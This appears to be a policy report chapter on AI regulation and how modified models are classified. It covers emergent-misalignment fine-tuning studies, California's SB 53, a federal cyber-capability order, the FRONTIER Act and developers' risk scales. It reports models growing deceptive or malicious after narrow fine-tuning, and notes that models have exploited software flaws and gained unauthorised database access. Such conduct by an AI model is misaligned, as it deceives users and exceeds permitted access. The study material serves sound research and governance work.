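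Even a successful experiment of this kind would only show that a proxy predicts changes in capability. It would provide little evidence about a model's propensities, meaning what the model tends to do. A model that can write a convincing lie might do so only when a novelist asks for one, but after further training it might start lying to customers, even though its capability profile is the same. The paper recognises that a model's propensities, and so its risk, can change while its capabilities stay fixed. It suggests adding a propensity profile but leaves the details to future work.

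### The emergent-misalignment experiments

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a small amount of narrow training could change a model's propensities across many subjects. After they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The training data consisted of 6,000 coding requests with flawed answers, according to OpenAI's study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025).

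The size of the effect depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the misalignment rate in the original experiment was 20 percent on eight questions but only 6 percent on another 48. Betley and colleagues chose the eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour but fixed the 48 in advance, so the lower figure is probably a better guide to how often the model went wrong.

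Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 5,400 examples and used a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on secure code as a control. On the original eight questions, 7.5 percent of the insecure-code model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.2 percent of the control's. The insecure-code model scored 63.5 percent on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, while the control scored 83 percent. But it refused 98.1 percent of the requests in a standard test of harmful prompts, compared with 99 percent for the control. An evaluator who checked only refusals would have seen almost no difference. CAPA might have shown a difference, but only if the evaluator had included questions like those in TruthfulQA.

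Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect and extended it to wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, again with 6,000 examples each. Fine-tuning on the wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct answers in the same subjects did not. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, the model suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewarded a model for bad answers instead of giving it examples to copy.

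The controls are a good test of compute and data as proxies. The correct and incorrect datasets had the same number of examples and covered the same subjects, so fine-tuning on each took roughly the same compute, but only the incorrect data made the model malicious. A threshold based on compute or the amount of data would have treated both modifications the same way.

Both kinds of fine-tuning also used very little compute. If the examples averaged 500 tokens, 6,000 of them would contain three million tokens. Training the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example on them once would take about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, or one seven-millionth of the original training compute. A modifier would need more than two million times as much compute to reach the one-third threshold.

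The amount of training makes some difference. For DeepSeek-V3.1, a very large open-weight model from China, Schreiber and Goldstein found no significant misalignment after 8 of 40 training steps, when the model had already learned at least 93 percent of the coding task. By step 40, the misalignment was strong. Stopping early avoided misalignment in five of the seven training runs where it had appeared, while keeping at least 90 percent of what the model had learned. But the difference between 8 and 40 steps is far too small to serve as a legal threshold.

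They also fine-tuned GPT-4o with a much lower learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly 98 percent of the performance on the coding task. The learning rate does not affect the compute per step, so a compute figure would not reflect this change.

### Different models, different changes

Emergent misalignment affects some models more than others. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code, mostly in two training runs each, and compared them with controls fine-tuned on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly misaligned in both runs. On a ten-point alignment scale, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.1 and 4.4 points below its controls, and Qwen3-235B 1.0 and 1.2 points below. Three more models showed the effect in only one run.

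Training on reckless medical advice, however, made all 12 models score worse on the same test. This is less surprising, since the test includes questions about human safety and harm that are close to the subject of the training.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, provide the best evidence on whether capability and propensity can change separately. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested each for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions on the subject of the fine-tuning, so a model trained on bad medical advice did not count as misaligned just for giving more of it. Models fine-tuned on harmless answers to the same prompts showed almost no increase in bad behaviour.

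Their measure takes account of how often the original model already misbehaved:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model's rate of deception rises from 20 to 40 percent, the shift is 0.25, because the 20-point rise is a quarter of the 80 points between the original rate and 100 percent. The researchers measured capability separately, with tests of science knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

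| Model | Average shift | Largest shift in one behaviour | Change in capability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.730 (hallucination) | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 (deception) | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 (deception) | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 (deception) | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 (deception) | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 (deception) | +0.6 |
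| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 (deception) | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 (deception) | +0.2 |

Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B behaved much worse after fine-tuning, although their average capability changed by less than two points. The study's capability profiles are based on different tests, but these results suggest that a model could become considerably more dangerous while its profile stayed almost the same. The result for Ministral-3-14B is less clear because the model lost nearly seven points of capability and some of its bad answers may simply be mistakes.

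A propensity profile would raise the same problem of choosing between L1, the total change, and L-infinity, the largest single change. Gemma-4-31B looks almost unchanged on average, but its shift in deception is large. That shift needs careful interpretation, because the original models already scored between 46 and 70 percent for deception. A shift of 0.425 from a rate of 50 percent means a rise to about 71 percent. For propensities, the largest single change seems at least as important as the total, since a model that deceives people much more often is not safe just because its other behaviour is the same.

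The two studies disagree about model size. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, though they warn that the largest ones may account for most of the correlation. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, and insecure code had produced a consistent effect only in models above 200 billion. The difference in range may explain the results for code, but not why Schreiber and Goldstein found an even stronger correlation with size for medical advice. Domingues and colleagues used only one training run per combination of model and dataset, so some of their differences could also be due to chance.

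### Better predictors and simpler tests

A model's internal activity may predict its behaviour better than compute does. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into components that people can try to interpret. One component, which they called a "toxic persona", became more active in all the emergently misaligned models they examined. Its activity rose even when 5 percent of the training data was malicious code or bad health advice, a level at which their behavioural tests detected no misalignment. The tests detected misalignment when 25 percent of the health data or 75 percent of the code was bad.

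*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found signs that the original model's internal activity on a question could help predict how misaligned the fine-tuned model's answer would be. Such methods need access to the model's internals, which customers who fine-tune through an API don't have, but the developer that hosts the model could run the checks for them.

Emergent misalignment can also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all of it from GPT-4o with only 120 correct examples in one part of their paper and 200 in another. Under a purely behavioural rule, a model might therefore become "new" after one short round of fine-tuning and return to its old legal identity after another. It would make little sense for a provider's duties to change each time.

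A lighter duty to test the model after fine-tuning and disclose large changes would fit these results better. Most ordinary fine-tuning probably does much less harm than the fine-tuning in these experiments, which mostly used deliberately bad data. When Wang and colleagues trained on text written by people, they found broad misalignment only if the model had become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. The tests need not be expensive. In Schreiber and Goldstein's main test, another AI model scores three answers to each of 240 short prompts.

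A test of whether a modified model is a new model should cover several kinds of behaviour. In experiments by Domingues and colleagues, models fine-tuned on insecure code scored zero on the original eight questions, but their average shift in discrimination was 0.18.

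## The United States: state disclosure duties and a secret federal threshold

The United States has no federal law that sorts AI models into tiers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since 1 January 2026, sorts them by training compute. In summer 2026 the federal government began a separate, voluntary scheme based on a classified test of how well models can attack computer systems. California publishes its threshold but lets developers decide which changes to a model are large enough to report. The federal government has not published its threshold or any rule on changes.

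### California's two classes of developer

SB 53 was California's second attempt to regulate the most advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls the new bill much narrower and "very light-touch". Other states followed a similar course. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled what the companies already did became law.

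The law applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, which is ten times the EU's threshold for its upper tier. According to AGORA's copy of the law, this figure includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore become a frontier model if its developer later added 2 × 10^25, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26. The law does not define "material", but immaterial modifications would rarely use enough compute to change the total much.

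Anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model is a "frontier developer". Those with more than $500 million in revenue are "large frontier developers" and have more duties.

| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Public report on each new or substantially modified model | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
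| Published safety framework | Not required | Required, with a review at least once a year |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Not required | To the Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | The same |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

A start-up with $400 million in revenue would have to publish only the basic facts about its model, however capable the model was. It would not risk a fine for failing to do so, because the penalties apply only to large developers and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them. The legislature knowingly accepted some of the danger this leaves, acknowledging in the law's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that California may then need further legislation.

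The risk assessments also cover only very large harms. A "catastrophic risk" is a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A modification that made a model much more likely to lie to customers would probably not appear in these assessments.

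### Who decides what is "substantially modified"

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), a legal commentary, also gives the interpretation that the law leaves the definition to the framework.

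The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that SB 53 does not prescribe standards or methods for these frameworks, but that a company must follow whatever it publishes. One developer might promise a new report whenever a model's score on a test of hacking ability rises by a certain amount, while another might promise one only when it releases a model under a new name. Each would have to follow its own definition, so customers could not assume that the absence of a new report meant the same thing in both cases.

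Leaving the definition to developers has advantages. They know which changes affect their models most and can include new tools or longer thinking time in the definition. A definition that legislators wrote in 2025 might also have quickly become outdated.

A developer can weaken the reporting duty by changing its own definition of a substantial modification. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could narrow its definition, release a modified model without a report, and publish the new definition almost a month later. The Attorney General could still sue over a materially false or misleading statement, but a narrow definition that the developer publishes is not false. Smaller frontier developers don't have to write a framework, so they must report substantial modifications without any definition to follow.

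The reporting duty also begins only when a developer makes the model available to someone else, and sharing it with an outside firm mainly for testing does not count. A company could retrain a model many times for its own use before having to publish anything. Large developers must send summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use to the state, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that the law does not specify what information about these models the summaries should contain. The paper proposes that developers say whether an internal model is a fine-tuned or distilled version of a public one, and that they report test scores after every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. This would give regulators a better record of how a model changed before its release.

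### Three changes under California's law

Suppose a large developer offers a model that it trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, then trains it with another 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The total rises to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but the model's classification stays the same because it was already above the threshold. The developer's framework determines whether it must publish a new report. Most sensible frameworks would probably count this much training as substantial, especially if it improved the model's abilities, but the law does not guarantee that they will.

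A developer might also leave the weights alone but loosen a filter that blocked questions about breaking into company networks. It is unclear whether this would create a modified model, because the law defines an AI model broadly as a "machine-based system" but identifies frontier models by their training. The framework may be more useful here than the reporting duty, because large developers must describe in it how they reduce catastrophic risks. If the developer committed to this filter in its framework, removing it would be a violation. The developer could rewrite the framework, but would then have to publish and explain the new version. If it had committed only to "appropriate safeguards", the public might never learn about the change.

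The clearest gap is a small fine-tune by another company. Suppose the developer has published its weights, and a software firm fine-tunes the model with 10^21 FLOP. More than 10^26 FLOP of training went into the resulting model, but SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute to train the model. On the most natural reading, this means the firm's own compute, so the firm has no duties under SB 53. The original developer must report on versions that it deploys, which would not normally include one that someone else made from downloaded weights. So no one would have to report a modification like those in the emergent-misalignment experiments, where fine-tuning on only a few thousand examples made models behave much worse.

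The same reading leaves a gap for much larger modifications. If one company trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 3 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, but neither company has used 10^26 FLOP itself. The model could then be a frontier model even though neither company is a frontier developer. A court might instead count the base model's compute toward the second company's total, since the law says that the total includes the original training run. In the EU, the one-third rule would make the second company a provider.

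### California's first year and the laws it inspired

Large developers have started to publish the required frameworks. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, has released a "Frontier Compliance Framework" and praised the law for leaving developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures. That flexibility makes it easier for a careful company to comply, but harder for the state to show that a careless one has broken the law.

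*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. The report appeared a little over a year after Newsom signed the law. By then, according to the report, models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases, so some risks that had been hypothetical were documented.

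They support the law but treat several basic matters as California's to decide, including which companies it should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. They also want the state to build its capacity to evaluate models and to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. This suggests that the "trust" half of the scheme is much more developed than the "verify" half.

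From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. By the same date, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer. The law does not require the department to review the term "substantially modified", although the department could presumably do so anyway.

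Ziosi and colleagues describe New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as similar frameworks inspired by SB 53. The similarity makes compliance easier for developers that operate nationally. But a developer usually releases the same update everywhere at once, so if states interpreted "substantial change" differently, the developer would probably have to follow the strictest interpretation and publish a report that some states did not require.

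### The federal "covered frontier model"

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It creates the category "covered frontier model", based on a model's ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks, not on training compute or the developer's revenue. The order came two months after Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), could find very complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them.

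The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark (a secret set of tests) and determine the threshold at which a model becomes "covered". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model has reached that threshold, after consulting other officials. The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order gives them no right to see the results or to challenge them in court.

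Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- It can work with the government to choose those partners, who use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

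The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release, as news reports often suggest. If only those partners receive the model for another month, the public may get it 60 days or more after the government does. An earlier draft asked for up to 90 days, according to a Politico report that SiliconANGLE cites.

The order says that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. But *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, says it contains "significant institutional architecture" and is the administration's first direct involvement in testing advanced models before release. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), by Skadden, another law firm, says the framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight. A company that declines to participate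 may also worry about its relations with the government, which is a potential customer and has imposed an export-control order on two of Anthropic's models.

A capability test can detect later changes to a model only if someone runs it again, and the order does not specify when to do so. It refers to models "under development" and to access before release, but does not mention models that change afterwards. If a model scored just below the threshold in June and its developer improved its coding skills in September, the developer could ask for another assessment, but the order does not require or suggest one.

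Weakening or removing a filter could push a model over the threshold if the NSA tests models as customers would receive them, but not if it tests them without their safeguards. Outsiders don't know which method the NSA uses, so they can't tell whether "covered" describes the weights or a particular configuration. A small fine-tune by another company raises a similar problem because the modified model may be better at hacking than the version the government tested.

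### An unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework in early August and invited technology companies to the White House to discuss it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed it was complete but gave no details. Semafor later reported that the White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not plan to publish the details.

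The main detail to reach the press was an exemption for open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported it in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, adding that the framework would concentrate on the most advanced products of American developers. Their three sources knew the policy and spoke anonymously, so the exemption is plausible but unconfirmed. The executive order does not distinguish between open and closed models.

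An exemption would probably make little difference as long as open models are less capable than the best American ones, which Dahlkamp and colleagues write was still the case. Many open models also come from Chinese companies that would be unlikely to show them to the NSA before release. But the exemption is hard to justify as a permanent rule in a scheme about dangerous capabilities. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw them, and anyone can fine-tune away the model's refusals. An open model that reached the threshold would therefore deserve more attention before release than a closed one. A developer could also use the exemption to avoid government testing by publishing the weights of a model that would otherwise be covered.

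### The case for and against a secret threshold

The benchmark concerns methods of attack, which governments normally keep secret. Semafor's columnist argues that the framework's real purpose is to give the government early knowledge of what new models can do, and that this could help with both attack and defence. Foreign governments might learn from a detailed public benchmark which weaknesses the NSA considers most serious. Developers could also train their models on published test questions, which would make the scores less informative.

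The same column presents the critics' argument that regulators do not use secret methods to approve medicines or secret tests of car safety. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the government can evaluate these models competently. The columnist accepts that secrecy does not inspire confidence, but thinks the more likely explanation is that the science is immature and there is not yet much to hide. If so, the case for secrecy is weaker, because outside researchers could help improve an immature test if they could examine it.

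Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, another law firm's advice, tells developers to begin evaluating whether their models may meet the forthcoming threshold. Skadden advises them to consider whether their release dates should allow for 30 days of government access. This advice is difficult to follow without knowing where the threshold is. A developer can ask about a particular model once it has something to test, but unlike with a compute threshold, it can't work out in advance whether next year's model will qualify.

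Buyers are in a worse position because the order gives them no way to ask whether a model is covered. It calls on agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate, so the category matters to organisations with little technical expertise. A bank that plans to use a new model to find flaws in its software can't tell whether the release will be delayed. If the developer later updates the model, the bank also won't know whether the government has tested the new version.

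The government could solve much of this by keeping the test questions secret but publishing a short description of the threshold, for instance that a covered model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The reasons for secrecy are strongest for the test questions and detailed results, and much weaker for the meaning of the category. The government could also publish the names and versions of the models it has tested, which would help buyers even without the scores. Proposals for a public hazard scale go further, but even a minimal label would make the scheme easier to plan around.

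### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has been considering a public alternative. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. They then split it into separate bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July, contains the rules for advanced models.

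The bill uses California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP and sorts developers into three tiers by their revenue and their spending on AI development. It measures both over the preceding 36 months and includes affiliates.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on new or substantially modified models; report critical safety incidents |
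| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, annual independent audit, registration |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

The bill counts development spending, which partly follows Ball and Ramakrishnan's recommendation and classifies some start-ups better than SB 53 does. A company that earned $60 million and spent $2 billion on AI over three years would be a large developer under the bill but not under SB 53. A company that spent the same amount but earned nothing would still be in the lowest tier, because a developer must meet both the revenue and spending conditions.

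The bill is also much clearer than SB 53 about changes to models. It defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are releasing a model's weights, enabling a new way to fine-tune it and adding a new feature. An under secretary of commerce for AI security would have 180 days after the law passed to issue more detailed criteria. Large developers would still describe how they identify substantial modifications, but they would have to do so within federal rules.

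This definition handles a weakened filter better than California's law does. Removing a filter changes how a company deploys a model. If the filter had been blocking help with cyberattacks, the company would probably need a new risk assessment.

The definition is less suitable for a large round of further training, which changes the model but may not change how it is deployed. The bill is also inconsistent on this point. Its explanation of how to count compute lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alongside any "other substantial modification", which implies that both are substantial modifications. A developer might have to report the retrained version as a new model anyway, but it would be simpler to mention changes to the weights in the definition.

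A company that made a small fine-tune of another developer's model would probably still not have to report it, for the same reason as in California. But the original developer would have to report when it published the weights or enabled a new method of fine-tuning, if that change called for a risk assessment. The bill therefore requires disclosure when a developer makes outside modifications possible, rather than each time someone makes one. This is practical because one open-weight model may have thousands of modified copies, but it works only if the developer's assessment covers what people are likely to do with the weights, including training away the safeguards.

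The under secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. Raising them would keep older or cheaper models from filling the upper tiers as technology improves, but it would not help if developers learned to build dangerous models with less than 10^26 FLOP. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold, but the bill would give the under secretary no similar power.

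The outside organisations that assess very large developers could partly make up for weaknesses in the definition. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), they could see unredacted records at any time, so they could notice an important change even if the developer did not consider it substantial. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could then restrict or suspend the model, initially for up to 45 days. Ordinary violations of the disclosure rules could cost up to $1 million per day, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

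The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office says the bill targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. Supporters can reasonably argue that one national definition of a substantial modification would be easier to follow than several state ones. But states could no longer correct a weak federal definition, and Congress usually revises its laws more slowly than states do.

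The FRONTIER Act had not become law by 1 December 2026. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a possible vote in December, but Democrats then won control of both chambers in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also require more reporting of safety incidents and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. If it passed in that form, developers might have to apply both a federal definition of a substantial modification and a stricter state one to the same update.

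## Developers' own risk levels and proposals for a common scale

Large AI developers also rate their own models on risk scales, mostly by testing what the models can do. They began before any law required it. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies for doing this, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of them had set capability thresholds.

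Newer rules build on developers' own scales. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its thresholds in its safety framework. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Neither defines the thresholds or tiers itself, so two companies can comply with the same rule using different scales.

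### Three companies' scales

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all start from threat models, which are plausible accounts of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. They identify the capabilities a model would need for that harm to occur, and use those capabilities as thresholds. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger protection against misuse and against theft of its weights.

| | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version 2.2 (until February 2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) |
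|---|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; AI research; cyber operations | CBRN weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |
| Levels | High and Critical | Numbered thresholds, such as CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 | "Critical capability levels" in each area |
| What triggers a new assessment | A new frontier model, a significant change in deployment, or an unexpectedly large gain | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | Regular testing, or an exceptional jump in ability |

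OpenAI defines High as a capability that significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as one that creates an unprecedented kind of threat. In biology, a High model can give meaningful help to a novice who wants to make a known threat. A Critical model can help an expert develop a dangerous new one, or can complete the whole process by itself when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, OpenAI must also have them during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

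OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry and added safeguards in response. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, the company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests or answer them safely, monitored conversations with classifiers, acted against abusive accounts and gave API customers a way to identify their users.

OpenAI's earlier scale also had "low" and "medium" levels. It rated GPT-4o low on CBRN risk and the later o1 medium, according to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). Version 2 has no level below High, so the scale no longer distinguishes a harmless model from one that almost reaches the threshold. For example, OpenAI described its deep research system, before safeguards, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats,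 but the current scale would classify that system only as below High.

Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold meant that a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CBRN-4 meant that a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. According to METR, Anthropic measured how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices, how well it automated parts of acquiring a pathogen and how it scored on a public biology benchmark. Anthropic tied its thresholds to "AI safety levels", each with stricter security and limits on use than the one before. It modelled these levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories, according to an earlier edition of METR's comparison.

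Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defines a critical capability level as the minimum ability a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route if nobody added safeguards. The company recommends security broadly in line with levels devised by the research institute RAND, but doesn't specify the measures because it expects them to change substantially. Before release, it reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The software vendor Future AGI (2026) reports that DeepMind added "Tracked Capability Levels" in April 2026 to get earlier signals of danger.

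### When a changed model needs a new assessment

Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic ran a full assessment when a model's effective compute had risen fourfold since the last one, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so if a developer finds a way to get the same result from half the operations, each operation counts double.

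A fourfold rise allows much more change than the EU's one-third rule, which applies once a modifier reaches 1.33 times the original compute. The six-month limit partly offsets this, because even small updates eventually lead to a new assessment. Version 3.0 relies more on Risk Reports, which Anthropic plans to publish every three to six months.

In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. A model could still become dangerous between two rounds, so the company planned "early warning" tests that a model would pass before it reached the critical level, which would leave time to prepare a response. Its 2025 framework calls more generally for regular tests of its most powerful models and for tests of any model that shows an exceptional jump in ability.

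OpenAI looks mainly at the kind of change. Its framework covers new frontier models and significant changes in how it deploys an existing one, such as releasing the weights, enabling fine-tuning or adding an important feature. It also covers updates and distilled models that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a substantial modification has almost the same examples, so OpenAI's internal rule may become the basis of a federal one.

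OpenAI's approach covers new tools and loosened restrictions better than a compute figure does, but someone must test an update, at least briefly, to discover that it is unexpectedly capable and needs a full assessment. A small fine-tune that changes a model's behaviour but not its abilities, like the one that made GPT-4o malicious, could also fail to set off any of the three companies' triggers. OpenAI's rule applies when the company first enables fine-tuning, but not each time a customer uses the fine-tuning service.

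### From GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this treatment as a precaution.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general goal.

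When OpenAI rates a model High as a precaution, it applies the safeguards without having shown that the model reached that level. This is sensible because capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, as Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. But a customer can't tell from the label alone whether OpenAI found the capability or couldn't rule it out.

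In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach its Critical risk level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity. It limited access to the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

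The definition gives no numbers, so OpenAI had to judge how many systems count as "many" and how well defended they must be. It also had to decide how much doubt justified assigning a higher level. In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out. Under the same rule, it would have treated Astra as Critical as soon as it made its announcement in August. The level therefore depends on the burden of proof as well as on test results, although the difference may have mattered little in practice because OpenAI tightened its controls anyway.

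The timing matters more for the Critical level than for High, because Critical requires safeguards during development. OpenAI had presumably done much of Astra's training by August. A company can apply such a rule from the start only if it predicts what the model will be able to do, or tests the model repeatedly during training and stops when the results become worrying.

Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity also leaves OpenAI with no higher level to assign. A later model could be far better at attacking computers and still be rated Critical. Signatories of the EU's Code, including OpenAI, are expected to have at least one tier that the model has not reached, so OpenAI would apparently need to add a level above Critical.

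### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and judged that it had reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. CB-1 covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. They roughly correspond to the older CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 thresholds, which also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

Evidence for the lower threshold is easier to obtain. A company can give two groups of novices the same harmless laboratory tasks, let only one group use the model, and measure the difference in their results. It still has to make difficult decisions about how large a difference counts as significant help and whether success at harmless tasks predicts success with a weapon.

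No responsible company can run a comparable experiment for new weapons. Testers can instead ask experts to work on parts of the problem, such as planning a difficult synthesis, and then estimate what a capable team could achieve with the model. If the model saves such a team a month but makes several serious mistakes, assessors might disagree about whether that counts as substantial help.

The finding that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2 is therefore less certain than a failed exam would be. It can mean that the evidence shows the model lacks the ability, or only that the evidence doesn't show the model has it. OpenAI put GPT-5.3-Codex in the higher class because of similar doubt. Companies should state which standard of proof they used, since companies with different standards could classify a model differently on the same evidence.

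### Why one company's High is not another's

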